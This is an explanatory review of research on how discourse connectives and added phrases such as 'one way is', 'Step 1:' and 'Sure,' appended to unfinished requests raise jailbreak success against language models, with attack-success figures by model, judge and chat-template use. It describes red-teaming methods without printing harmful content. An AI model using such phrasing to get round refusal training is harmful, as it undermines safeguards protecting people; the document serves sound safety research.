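# How discourse connectives steer language models between refusing and complying

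## Discourse relations, connectives and refusals

A discourse relation is the way one stretch of text bears on another. A sentence can give an example of what the previous sentence described, continue from it, or contrast with it. Discourse connectives are words and phrases that signal such a relation, like "for example", "then" and "but". Linguists have long studied them as aids to human readers. They now also matter for language model safety, because adding a few such words to a request that a model would normally decline can change whether it declines. Why they have this effect is much less clear, partly because a connective does several things to a text at once.

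### What a connective leads a reader to expect

Changing the connective between "Ana spent a quiet evening at home" and "She phoned her sister" changes how the two sentences relate and what can sensibly come next. With "for example", the call is one of the things that made up the quiet evening, and another restful pastime could follow. With "then", the call comes after the quiet part, and the next event of the night could follow. With "but", the call breaks the quiet, and an account of a quarrel between the sisters could follow.

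A connective leads readers to expect a certain kind of continuation before they read it. Someone who has read only "Ana spent a quiet evening at home, but" already knows roughly what sort of thing is coming. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (Li, Allein and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on human readers and cites evidence that people need more time for a two-clause sentence when its connective signals the wrong relation. The studies it reviews have conflicting results on whether connectives also improve what readers understand in the end.

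"For example" signals elaboration, in which the second stretch gives more detail about the first. "Then" signals continuation, in which the second carries on at the same level. "But" signals contrast, in which the second conflicts with the first or with what the first led the reader to expect. None of these relations strictly needs its connective. If no connective joins Ana's two sentences, most readers will still take the phone call as part of the evening.

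### Three schemes for labelling relations

Annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text, start from connectives when they label discourse relations. *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation* (Prasad, Webber and Joshi, 2014) describes the procedure. Where a text contains an explicit connective, the annotator marks it and the two stretches of text it joins, then chooses a sense. Where two neighbouring sentences have no connective between them, the annotator looks for one that would fit without changing the meaning, writes it in as an implicit connective, and labels its sense. Version 2.0 of the treebank, presented in *The Penn Discourse TreeBank 2.0* (Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues, 2008), holds 18,459 explicit relations and 16,224 implicit ones.

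The senses form a hierarchy with four at the top. Temporal covers order in time, Contingency covers causes and conditions, Comparison covers differences and disappointed expectations, and Expansion covers details, examples, additions and alternatives. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) match "for example" to Instantiation (under Expansion), "then" to Precedence (under Temporal) and "however" to Concession (under Comparison). "But" often marks Concession too. *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, from LDC, the consortium that distributes the treebank, includes a passage in which small businesses greet cheaper health insurance as a dream come true, "But then they wake up to a nightmare". The label is Concession because the second part denies what the first led one to expect. The scheme has a separate label, Contrast, for plain differences, though both are contrast in the broad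 sense.

In the counts that Prasad, Webber and Joshi give for each sense, about 69% of the Comparison relations have an explicit connective, against about 42% of the Expansion relations. Because writers often leave an elaboration unmarked, deleting "for example" from a prompt may leave the elaboration intact. Deleting "but" is more likely to remove the contrast, since writers usually mark contrasts explicitly.

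Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988, starts from the writer's purpose. In most of its relations, one stretch of text, the nucleus, carries the main point and the other, the satellite, supports it. In the "for example" version, Ana's quiet evening is the nucleus and the phone call is the satellite, because the text keeps its point without the call. Sequences and plain contrasts usually join two nuclei of equal weight. Annotators join the linked stretches into larger ones until a single tree covers the whole text. The best-known English collection, the *RST Discourse Treebank*, has 385 documents, according to its SIGANN page. They come from the same newspaper corpus that the Penn annotators used, so *How compatible are our discourse annotations?* (2017) could map one set of labels onto the other.

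The third scheme, Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, comes from Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides. It represents a text as a graph whose nodes are clauses, or groups of clauses, and whose edges are relations. As Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026) note in *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, it can handle conversations among several people, which makes it the most natural fit for a request and a reply. Its distinctive idea is to divide relations into coordinating and subordinating ones. In Continuation, a coordinating relation, the new clause sits beside the last one, and the text continues from the new clause. Narration, also coordinating, links events told in time order. In Elaboration, a subordinating relation, the new clause sits beneath the old one, and later clauses can still attach to the old one. If "It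 did her good" comes after "For example, she phoned her sister", the word "it" can easily mean the whole evening. After "Then she phoned her sister", it more likely means the call. If a model tracks anything like this structure, a request remains the topic when "for example" follows it but may not when "then" does.

Such labels are quite reliable at the four-sense level. Prasad, Dinesh and colleagues reported that annotators agreed on 94% of top-level senses in version 2.0, 84% at the second level and 80% at the third. Agreement falls when the wording provides fewer cues. Prasad, Forbes Riley and Lee (2017), in *Towards Full Text Shallow Discourse Relation Annotation*, found 62% overall agreement on implicit relations that cross a paragraph break.

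Some of the disagreement reflects the language, because one connective can mark several relations. "Since" can give a time, a reason, or both. Annotators of version 2.0 gave two senses to 999 explicit connectives, or 5.4%, and Prasad, Webber and Joshi think the true share is higher. In an earlier experiment that offered "both" as a choice, two annotators used it for 22% and 28% of the cases of "when"; in the finished treebank the figure was 18.6%. Context can also add relations. In another study that Prasad, Webber and Joshi describe, crowd workers saw two clauses with a gap before the word "instead" and chose a conjunction to fill it. For one item 50 of 52 workers chose "but", and for another 49 of 52 chose "so". Both items used "instead", and the surrounding sentences supplied the rest of the relation. An experiment that changes only the connective may therefore change more than one relation.

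A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Many of the phrases used in jailbreak research are not connectives in the treebank's sense. The annotators did not mark "actually" as a connective. They treated "One reason is" as an alternative way of expressing a relation that a connective could have expressed, and "one way is", which is common in jailbreak studies, seems similar. "Connecting phrase" is therefore a safer term for any phrase that is added after a request and encourages the model to keep writing.

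### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

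In this procedure, a refusal is a reply in which words like "I'm sorry" became likely early on, and there is no separate step for deciding whether to refuse. Once a connective is in the text, the probability of every later word depends on it.

Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text, because prediction alone does not teach it to decline anything. They either train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or collect judgments about which of two replies is better and reward the model for the preferred kind. Both methods make refusal more likely after requests that resemble the training examples. How far refusal generalizes beyond those examples has to be tested.

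The model receives a conversation as one run of tokens, so developers insert markers, called the chat template, to show where the user's text stops and the model's reply begins. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the template out, which can change the results considerably. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, compared complete harmful questions with incomplete prompts, which break off mid-sentence and in most cases end with one of nine connecting phrases. Without the template, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful replies to 32.9% of the complete questions and 57.9% of the incomplete ones. With the template, the figures were 16.7% and 18.2%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the template instead raised the rates, from 24.3% to 42.4% for complete questions and from 32.6% to 65.5% for incomplete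 ones.

The incomplete prompts did more damage in every condition, as Kim and colleagues stress, but for Llama the template shrank the gap from 25 points to 1.5, a difference that chance could easily produce on a set of 210 questions. A result obtained without the template should not be taken as a result about the chatbot that ordinary users meet.

### What counts as a successful attack

Percentages like these are attack success rates: the share of harmful prompts whose replies a judge counts as harmful. Kim and colleagues write it as

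$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Harmful}(Y_i) > \tau\right]$$

where $Y_i$ is the reply to prompt $i$, a second language model scores its harmfulness from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the bar that the score has to clear. They set $\tau$ at 0, so any score above zero is a success for the attack. This is a very low bar. Their own instructions to the judge describe scores up to 0.2 as "No harmful content", which means that some replies count as successful attacks although the rubric calls them safe.

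The rate remains higher for incomplete prompts than for complete ones as the threshold rises to 0.8. Across the tests, it was 26.4% for complete prompts and 38.4% for incomplete ones at a threshold of 0, 13.8% and 25.0% at 0.5, and 9.2% and 17.5% at 0.8. The gap narrows from 12 percentage points to about 8, but the ratio of the incomplete rate to the complete rate grows from roughly 1.5 to nearly 2. The gap disappears only at 0.9, because almost no reply scores that high.

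The choice of judge matters even more. Kim and colleagues gave one set of Llama replies to four judges. Their usual judge, a Google model called Gemma-3-12B, rated 32.9% of the replies to complete prompts and 63.3% of those to incomplete prompts as harmful. Human judges rated 24.8% and 47.1% as harmful. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic content filter, flagged 5.7% and 18.1%, and a larger Llama model's rates fell between those of the humans and Gemma. All four judges found more harmful replies to incomplete prompts, but their rates differed widely, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the judge and the threshold for harm match.

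Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, instead classified each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic reply or an unclear case. They did not grade on-topic replies for quality or accuracy, so a vague or mistaken answer to a harmful question counted the same as a useful one.

Low scores can also mislead. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no refusal training, scored 0% on complete questions in the tests by Kim and colleagues because it stopped almost at once and wrote nothing of substance, not because it refused. Reply length also matters when a model starts to comply and then refuses. Kim and colleagues found that refusals of incomplete prompts mostly came after the sentence had ended. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut every reply off at 32 tokens, about one longish sentence, so they could easily have missed late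 refusals.

### Where the phrase stands

Suppose a user asks a model how to descale a kettle, and the phrase "for example" appears in the exchange. If the phrase comes before the marker that closes the user's message, it is part of what the user said. It then either links two parts of the user's text, or the second part is missing.

A connective can also come at the start of the reply, just after the marker that opens the model's turn. The model then treats it as the beginning of its own answer. Someone who controls the raw input can put the words there directly, but an ordinary user can only ask the model to begin that way. Deng and colleagues moved the same phrase from inside the user's message to just after the end of that message, and attack success rose substantially in both models they tested. Without a chat template, the two positions are the same, because nothing marks where the request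 ends.

The connective can also appear later, in the reply or in the reasoning that many current models write before they reply. The model normally produces the connective itself in these positions, though researchers can insert one to see how the model continues. Finally, a connective can link turns. A user who has received an answer about kettles, or a refusal, may open the next message with "then" or "for example", and that message makes sense only in light of the previous exchange.

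The same connective can mark a different discourse relation depending on its position. For example, "but" contrasts what follows with the request when it comes after a request, and with the refusal when it comes after a sentence of refusal.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The usual terms for explaining jailbreaks come from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways refusal training fails. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded.

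The researchers called the first of these "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. In their main example, the prompt includes a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply with agreement, and the model follows it. Ordinary text seldom turns to refusal after such an opening, so the model's training in text prediction makes it less likely to refuse. When the researchers replaced the agreeing opening with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer produced the restricted content.

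Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers a far larger and more varied body of text than refusal training does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form and answer it competently, even though refusal training never covered that form. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem, and might worsen the mismatch by widening what the model understands.

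Both ideas are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes mismatched generalization as the hypothesis to test. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not yet understand well, and connectives show why two categories may be too few. If a model complies with a harmful question ending in "for example", its tendency to predict a likely continuation may have overridden its refusal training, or that training may have contained hardly any questions with that ending. Either explanation fits, and neither establishes whether the meaning of the phrase played a part.

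### Four rival explanations

The simplest candidate explanation is grammatical: the model finishes an incomplete sentence because sentences in its training data are nearly always finished. If so, "for example", "then" and "but" should do about equal harm when they leave the sentence equally open. Replacing the open phrase with a full stop should remove most of the effect. When the model does refuse, the refusal should tend to start at the first sentence boundary, where one sentence ends and the next can begin.

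A second explanation is that a connective's effect comes from the meaning of the relation it signals. "For example" calls for details of the thing requested, which a refusal withholds, and "but" calls for something that runs against what came before. If this is right, near-synonyms such as "for example" and "for instance" should have similar effects, and phrases with different meanings should have different effects even when the grammar is equally open. The most telling prediction is that the effect of "but" should reverse with context, since grammar alone gives no reason for a reversal. "But" should make help more likely after a refusal, and a warning or refusal more likely after the start of a harmful answer.

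The third candidate explanation is unfamiliar wording, a small-scale form of mismatched generalization. Refusal training consists mostly of complete, ordinary requests, so an odd ending takes the prompt outside what the model learned to refuse. If so, odd endings without a connective should also make the model comply. Training the model to refuse after "for example" should remove that phrase's effect, but not the effect of phrases unlike it. The discourse relation should make no difference between equally familiar phrases.

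The last explanation is commitment. Some phrases commit the speaker to an agreement. Someone who has said "Sure" has accepted the request, and someone who has said "one way is" has at least accepted that an answer is coming. What follows then stays consistent with that agreement. If this is right, position should matter a great deal, because "sure" commits the model to helping only when it appears in the model's own turn. An agreeing phrase should also keep its effect when it is a complete sentence. "Then" should have little effect because it doesn't express agreement.

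More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model, and the phrases that work best as attacks tend to be the least useful for telling which. "Sure," with its comma leaves a sentence open, agrees to the request, and may well be rare at the end of a request in refusal training, so grammar, commitment and unfamiliar wording would explain its success equally well. Comparisons that hold most of these properties fixed are more informative, such as the same word with a comma and with a full stop, the same phrase on either side of the boundary between user and model, or two connectives that leave the sentence equally open but have opposite meanings.

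## Whether language models use what a connective means

If "for example" weakens refusals because it calls for details, the model must be using what "for example" means. Researchers can check whether it does on harmless text, where refusal training plays no part. This is difficult because a model may react to a connective without using its meaning. For instance, it may have learned that "but" often appears near complaints. To use the meaning, it has to work out how the words after "but" relate to the words before it.

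### Omitting and switching connectives

Li and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their 2023 study. They tested nine systems, all older than today's chatbots, that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. A simple classifier then used these numbers for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive or whether two sentences meant the same thing. Six systems took word order into account. The other three averaged the numbers for the individual words, so they produced the same list for "I go to the doctor because I am sick" and "I am sick because I go to the doctor".

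Error rates rose when the researchers hid one connective in each sentence, and they rose most when the hidden word was "though" or "instead". This is only weak evidence that the systems relied on contrast, because error rates rose about as much for the averaging systems as for the others, and an average can't represent which clause contrasts with which. Part of the explanation is that a connective can help predict a review's verdict regardless of what it connects. In one set of reviews, 58% of those containing "instead" were negative and only 20% were positive.

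Replacing "because" with "also", "then" or "but" was more informative. Errors rose with every substitute, most of all with "but". This time they rose more in the systems that track word order than in the averaging ones, as one would expect if the order-tracking systems were relating the connective to the clauses around it.

### Discursive circuits

Miao and Kan also switched connectives, but they looked inside the model for the parts that respond to the switch. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it the start of a short text, a connective and two possible endings, and it had to choose the ending that fits. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right ending is "he goes to the canteen". After "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". These prompts form a contrastive pair, meaning that only the connective differs and the right answer changes with it.

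The dataset has 27,754 instances, each containing an original text and a version with a different connective and ending. The originals come from collections that linguists had already annotated under the Penn, RST and SDRT schemes. For each original connective, Miao and Kan picked five others that signal different relations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a suitable ending for each. Some instances pair "for example" with "however", and others pair "then" with "for example", so the data cover elaboration, continuation and contrast. One of the two researchers checked 40 instances and found all valid.

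Activation patching finds the relevant parts of the model. The researcher first runs the model on the "so" prompt and saves its activations, the numbers that its components pass to one another. The researcher then runs the model on the "but" prompt, replacing only the activation at one connection between two components with the one from the "so" run. If the model now leans further towards "he goes to the canteen", that connection carries information that affects the choice. Because the prompts differ only in the connective, this information must ultimately come from the connective.

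In symbols, the effect of a connection $e$ is

$$g(e) = L(x_{\text{but}} \mid e \leftarrow e_{\text{so}}) - L(x_{\text{but}})$$

where $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the ending that suits "so". Testing every connection separately would take very long, so Miao and Kan estimated all the effects together from the model's gradients, which was about a thousand times faster. They ranked the connections by the size of their effect and called the top ones a "discursive circuit". Each relation has its own.

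To check a circuit, they copied only its activations from the original run into the run with the switched connective. They then measured how much of the full model's preference for the original ending came back:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{patch}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the model's score for the original ending minus its score for the alternative. The denominator comes from an ordinary run on the original prompt. Before any patching, faithfulness is negative because the model scores the alternative higher.

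Circuits with about 0.2% of the model's connections reached about 90% faithfulness, averaged over 13 relations from the Penn scheme. Around 200 connections were enough, while 200 random ones restored almost nothing. A more demanding comparison used the circuit for a different language task, predicting "John" after "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to". This circuit levelled off at about 50% faithfulness, so perhaps half of what a discursive circuit restores comes from general mechanisms for predicting words. For "and" and "in other words", the "John" circuit did at least as well as the discursive ones. It fell furthest behind on contrasts and causes, so these relations give the best evidence of mechanisms specific to discourse.

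The circuits for any two relations also share 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, while each shares only about 20 with the "John" circuit. GPT-2 seems to have common machinery for relating clauses, with smaller parts that distinguish the relations.

Miao and Kan then applied the circuits from the Penn data to texts annotated under other schemes. With about 200 connections, these circuits did nearly as well as circuits derived from the new texts. Transfer was weakest on the SDRT data, where circuits with 100 connections reached only 50% faithfulness. Those texts are chat messages between players of an online board game, full of interjections and dropped subjects that are rare in newspapers, so the style may be a bigger obstacle than the annotation scheme. Still, the weak transfer to chat matters here because refusals also happen in conversation.

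A larger problem is that GPT-2 medium could hardly do the task at first. After training on the format alone, it chose correctly for 46% of the original prompts and 58% of the switched ones, where guessing would give 50%. Miao and Kan then trained it on separate examples of the task, which raised its accuracy to 80%. The circuits therefore show that a small model can learn to choose endings by connective, but not that it normally does so.

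The model may even have learned a shortcut from its training. GPT-4o-mini was told to make the relations as obvious as possible and was given negation as a way to express contrast, so a model could do well on this material by pairing "but" with whichever ending sounds more negative.

### "So" and "yet" in two instruction-tuned models

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) designed a test that makes this kind of shortcut much harder. The model fills a gap with "able" or "unable". If John studied hard, "so he was ___ to pass the exam" needs "able", and "yet he was ___ to pass the exam" needs "unable". If someone breaks rules, the answers swap, with "so" leading to being unable to join the team and "yet" to being able to. Adding "not" to the first clause swaps them again. Because neither connective always goes with the same answer, the model has to combine the connective with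 what the first clause describes.

The two models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both trained to follow instructions. The Llama model is closely related to the one Kim and colleagues used in their jailbreak tests. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.96, and Mistral's was 0.80. Unlike GPT-2, neither model needed training on the task.

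Bhattacharyya and Wein also used activation patching, swapping the activations at "so" and "yet". The swap flipped the answer in the early to middle layers but not in later ones. By then the information had moved to the last token of the prompt, where a swap began to flip the answer at around layer 15 of 32. A model predicts the first word of its reply from that last token, so information about the relation could affect whether it refuses.

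This is better evidence than the GPT-2 circuits, but there is less of it. The test set had only 30 examples, and the study covered cause and contrast but not elaboration or continuation. Surface patterns also seem to have played some part. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama did best if the examples and the question either all contained "not" or all lacked it.

### Inferences about invented things

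Common knowledge can help a model with sentences about exams, because people who study usually pass. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) removes this help by using invented words. A reader can conclude from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" leads to the same conclusion, since "although" signals that the preference is unexpected for someone who hates leafy vegetables.

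The researchers wrote 740 such texts and put each into 12 question templates, making 8,880 items. They tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Relation | Typical connectives | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantiation | "for example", "such as" | Whether one invented thing is a kind of the other | Most models near chance; the best reached 82% |
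| Cause | "because", "so" | Whether the preferred thing has a property | 13 of 17 models at least 5 points above chance; only one above 75% for both reasons and results |
| Concession | "although", "but" | Whether the preferred thing has a property | All 17 models at chance |
| Time order | "then", "after" | Which of two events began first | Generally above chance, but very uneven |

Models failed most clearly on concession, often doing worse than guessing when the sentence opened with "although" or "even though". Vocabulary can't fully explain this, because the causal items use the same words for loving, hating and preferring. Replacing the invented words with real ones improved the results, but concession improved least.

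These items are hard, though, because the reader has to work out what the hatred would normally lead to, notice that "although" cancels it, and then conclude something about wugs. A model might recognize that "but" introduces something unexpected and still answer wrongly. If this simpler ability is enough to turn a reply towards or away from refusal, failing this test would not matter much.

Near-synonyms could affect refusals differently even if meaning drives the effect, because a model can handle one phrase better than the other. The models averaged 63% on items with "for example" but only 53% on items with "for instance".

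Good scores on "then" are weak evidence that a model uses the word's meaning, because a model can get them by always naming the event mentioned first. This strategy scores 92.5% on items that mention events in the order they happened, but only 56.4% on items where the connective marks the reverse order, as "after" does.

Brubaker and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger size or instruction tuning, and models did no better on more frequent connectives. But a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained to reason before answering beat related models on everything except concession. All 17 models are small by the standards of late 2026, so today's leading models may well handle concession better.

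### Naming the relation

Most tests of newer models measure how well they name relations. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) had several models choose from 17 labels for the relation between two stretches of text. GPT-5-mini, at its higher reasoning setting, scored 47% on texts labelled under the Penn scheme, 47% on RST and 38% on SDRT. The best specialised system, which was trained on such labels and has fewer than 4 billion parameters, scored 79%, 65% and 83%.

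Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar labels. In a separate test, Li and Carenini asked models which function the word "otherwise" served in a sentence. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 72% when the prompt defined each function and gave an example. Naming a relation is also a different skill from using it, since most people use "then" correctly without having heard of the label "Continuation".

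In October 2026, Tomisaki and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on chat between pairs of players building structures in the game *Minecraft*, translated from English into Japanese. The model had to identify which earlier messages or actions each new one related to, and how. With no sample dialogues, its F1 scores were 0.55 for Elaboration, 0.55 for Contrast and 0.11 for Continuation. With four, they were 0.73, 0.73 and 0.40. A Llama-3 model trained on this kind of data scored only 0.45 for Continuation. If models also handle continuation poorly when they write, there is less reason to expect "then" to change refusals through its meaning.

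The same researchers deleted connectives from the input to their trained Llama-3 models. This made little difference for most of the connectives they examined, but deleting *demo*, the Japanese for "but", made Contrast much harder to identify. The models relied mainly on the relations labelled earlier in the dialogue, and much less on what the earlier messages said. Li and colleagues had also found that hiding contrastive words did more harm than hiding words like "and". Both results fit the Penn counts. Writers usually mark contrasts explicitly, so a model has many chances to learn that "but" signals a contrast and fewer to learn to recognise a contrast without it.

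### From relations to refusals

These experiments support the premise, at least for some relations. Models can represent discourse relations, and changing a connective can change how they continue a text in a way that fits the new connective's meaning. The evidence is strongest for cause and contrast, which the able/unable test covers, less consistent for "for example", and weak for "then".

None of this shows that refusal depends on discourse relations. Miao and Kan introduce their work by linking discourse structure to safe or ethical behaviour, as do Bhattacharyya and Wein, but neither experiment includes a harmful request. A model could correctly represent "for example" as a call for details and still comply for another reason, such as that the sentence is unfinished.

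Activation patching could help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could take a model that refuses a request followed by "however" but complies when it is followed by "for example", and find the circuits that distinguish the two relations in harmless text. They could then copy only those circuits' activations from the "however" run into the "for example" run. If the model then refused, the relation would be at least part of the cause. If it still complied, the model might be representing the relation without using it to decide whether to refuse. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, are known to affect refusal, so researchers could also check whether these circuits include them.

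In a simpler study, annotators would label how the parts of each harmful prompt relate. The study would then compare refusal rates between labels for prompts with similar grammar. None of the studies cited here does this. Their experiments on refusal vary the phrases, and a new phrase usually changes the prompt's grammar or familiarity as well as the relation.

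## Nine phrases added to unfinished requests

The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues examined when and how unfinished requests lead models to write harmful content. Part of it compared nine connecting phrases. The researchers wrote 210 harmful questions, 30 in each of seven categories such as fraud, malware and hate speech, and prepared eleven versions of each. For a harmless request, the complete version might be "How can I descale a kettle?" Another version replaces the question mark with a comma, and the other nine add a phrase after the comma, as in "How can I descale a kettle, one way is".

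Kim and colleagues call such a phrase an "attractor", which they define as a phrase that keeps the request from reaching the end of its sentence and leads the model to continue with harmful content. The second part of this definition assumes the effect being tested. "Actually," did not have that effect, since harmful replies became less common after it.

The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (two from Google's Gemma 3 family, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), as well as the base version of the Llama model. Attacks succeeded 12 percentage points more often with incomplete questions than with complete ones at the study's very low threshold for harm, and 11 points more often at a threshold of 0.5.

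Human raters also found a large gap, but they read only Llama's replies, and the incomplete prompts all ended in "First,". Llama seems to have run without its chat template for this check, because the usual judge's rate for the complete questions was 32.9%, the same as in the run without a template. Human raters did not check the other eight phrases or the Gemma models, whose replies were judged by another Gemma model.

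Llama showed a similar gap on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a collection for testing whether models refuse too readily. Its attack success rate was 59.0% for complete prompts and 75.1% for incomplete ones. So these models give harmful replies more often when requests are unfinished, at least when they receive them as raw text. The evidence is less clear on whether the added phrase matters, and least clear on whether any effect it has comes from a discourse relation.

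### Matching the phrases to annotation categories

Kim and colleagues drew their nine categories from earlier jailbreak research. They acknowledge that no established linguistic framework supports the categories, although names such as "Illustrative" and "Corrective" sound like discourse relations. The table below matches each phrase to the nearest label in the Penn scheme, but only the match for "For example," is firm.

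| Phrase and the study's category | Nearest label | Penn 2.0 connective? | What the grammar still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For example," (Illustrative) | Instantiation, a kind of elaboration | Yes | A clause, or nothing if it belongs to the question |
| "First," (Sequential) | List or order in time, close to continuation | No | A clause |
| "Step 1:" (Structural) | List or order in time, close to continuation | No | An instruction or other clause |
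| "One way is" (Methodological) | Answer to a question | No, but similar to an alternative wording | The rest of the clause |
| "by using" (Instrumental) | None; it introduces a means | No | A noun phrase |
| "According to" (Attributive) | Attribution, which is not a discourse relation | No | A noun phrase, and perhaps a clause |
| "Actually," (Corrective) | None fixed; often close to contrast | No | A clause |
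| "Hypothetically," (Hypothetical) | None; it comments on one statement | No | A clause |
| "Sure," (Affirmative) | None; it accepts the request | No | A clause, though "sure" can stand alone |

Of the nine phrases, only "for example" is among the 100 connectives in the Penn Discourse Treebank Project's *pdtb annotation manual*. The manual counts an expression as a connective only if it relates two events, states or propositions. Annotators labelled 194 of the 196 uses of "for example" as Instantiation. The manual excludes "frankly" and "probably" because each comments on a single statement, and "hypothetically" works the same way. It also excludes words like "well" and "anyway", which organise a conversation without relating two propositions. "Sure" and many uses of "actually" seem to belong with them. "According to" attributes a claim to a source, and the annotators recorded attribution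 separately from discourse relations.

"One way is" resembles the alternative wordings that the annotators marked separately from connectives. But here the phrase follows a question, so the text after it is also an answer. *GDTB* (2024), a collection of discourse annotations from several genres, labels the relation between a question and its answer "hypophora". That label would fit any version in which the model goes on to answer, so changing the phrase may not change the main relation between request and reply.

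Even "for example" may not work as a connective in these prompts. In "How can I descale a kettle, for example," the phrase can apply to the kettle, as one of several things the user might want to descale. The manual excludes uses where "for example" modifies a noun phrase. "By using" and "according to" can also extend the question instead of starting an answer. A model might complete the first with "vinegar?" and the second with "the manufacturer?".

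The nine phrases cover discourse relations unevenly. "For example" is the only one that signals elaboration, "First," and "Step 1:" come close to continuation, and "Actually," is the only candidate for contrast. The study does not include "then", "but" or "however".

### The strongest and weakest phrases

"One way is" and "Step 1:" raised attack success the most. "Hypothetically," and "Actually," lowered it below the rate for complete questions. The decrease is more surprising. Both phrases leave the sentence unfinished, so they should also have raised attack success if models complied simply because they had a sentence to finish.

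Kim and colleagues propose that a phrase works better when a refusal fits badly after it. This seems right for the extremes: "One way is I can't help with that" is ungrammatical, while "Actually, I can't help with that" is an ordinary sentence. But they didn't measure how well a refusal fits after each phrase, so the explanation mostly restates the ranking. A researcher could measure fit separately, for instance by recording the probability of a standard refusal after each phrase in harmless requests, and then check whether it predicts attack success.

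They offer their more specific explanations as guesses. They suggest that "Hypothetically," increases "psychological distance", so that the model treats the request as a scenario. It is not obvious why this should make a model safer. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 models using their chat templates. The conditional form got the most harmful replies from every model. Adding "Hypothetically," is not the same as using a conditional sentence, but both present the request as a supposition, and they had opposite effects.

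The suggested explanation for "Actually," is that a correction makes the model reassess what came before. That would be an effect of contrast and would support the view that discourse relations matter. Another possible explanation is that people often write "Actually," after a question because they have changed their mind. A model that continues the text without a chat template may therefore write that the user no longer needs an answer, or ask about something else. The judge would rate the reply as harmless, even though the model never refused.

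The table's last column allows a rough test of the grammatical explanation. "One way is", "by using" and "According to" stop in the middle of a phrase, so a refusal can't follow them grammatically. After the other six, a new clause can begin. If only grammar mattered, the first group should do the most harm. The success of "One way is" and the weakness of "Actually," and "Hypothetically," fit that prediction. But "Step 1:" was among the strongest phrases, even though "Step 1: I can't help with that" is odd but grammatical. Its success is easier to explain by what readers expect after a numbered step.

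### Two phrases with the same grammar

An earlier workshop version of the study, *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), contains a more useful comparison. It used only two phrases, "one way is" and "one possible example is". Both end in "is", so they leave the sentence unfinished in the same way. The table below gives the share of replies that contained harmful content. The number in brackets is the part of that share in which a refusal followed the harmful content.

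| Model | Complete question | "one possible example is" | "one way is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% (5) | 32% (8) | 59% (13) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% (0) | 10% (7) | 30% (26) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0% (0) | 56% (7) | 73% (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% (3) | 44% (5) | 67% (26) |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% (2) | 21% (12) | 42% (30) |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 13% (5) | 47% (15) | 53% (21) |

"One way is" did more harm in all six models, by 6 to 27 percentage points. Both prompts have an unfinished clause, so that can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in either paper that a phrase's meaning matters as well as its grammar.

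The score difference between "one way is" and "one possible example is" is still weak evidence about refusal. Describing a method is often more harmful than naming an example, so a judge could score "one way is" higher even if the model declined equally often after both phrases. "One way is" also fits a question that begins "How can I" more naturally than "one possible example is" does, so the difference may come from how well the phrase matches the question.

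A phrase such as "one problem is" would have been a useful third condition. It leaves the clause unfinished at the same point, but the natural continuation is something that counts against the request. If attack success then fell to the level of complete questions, contrast would explain the results far better than grammar. If it stayed high, the unfinished clause would probably be the main cause.

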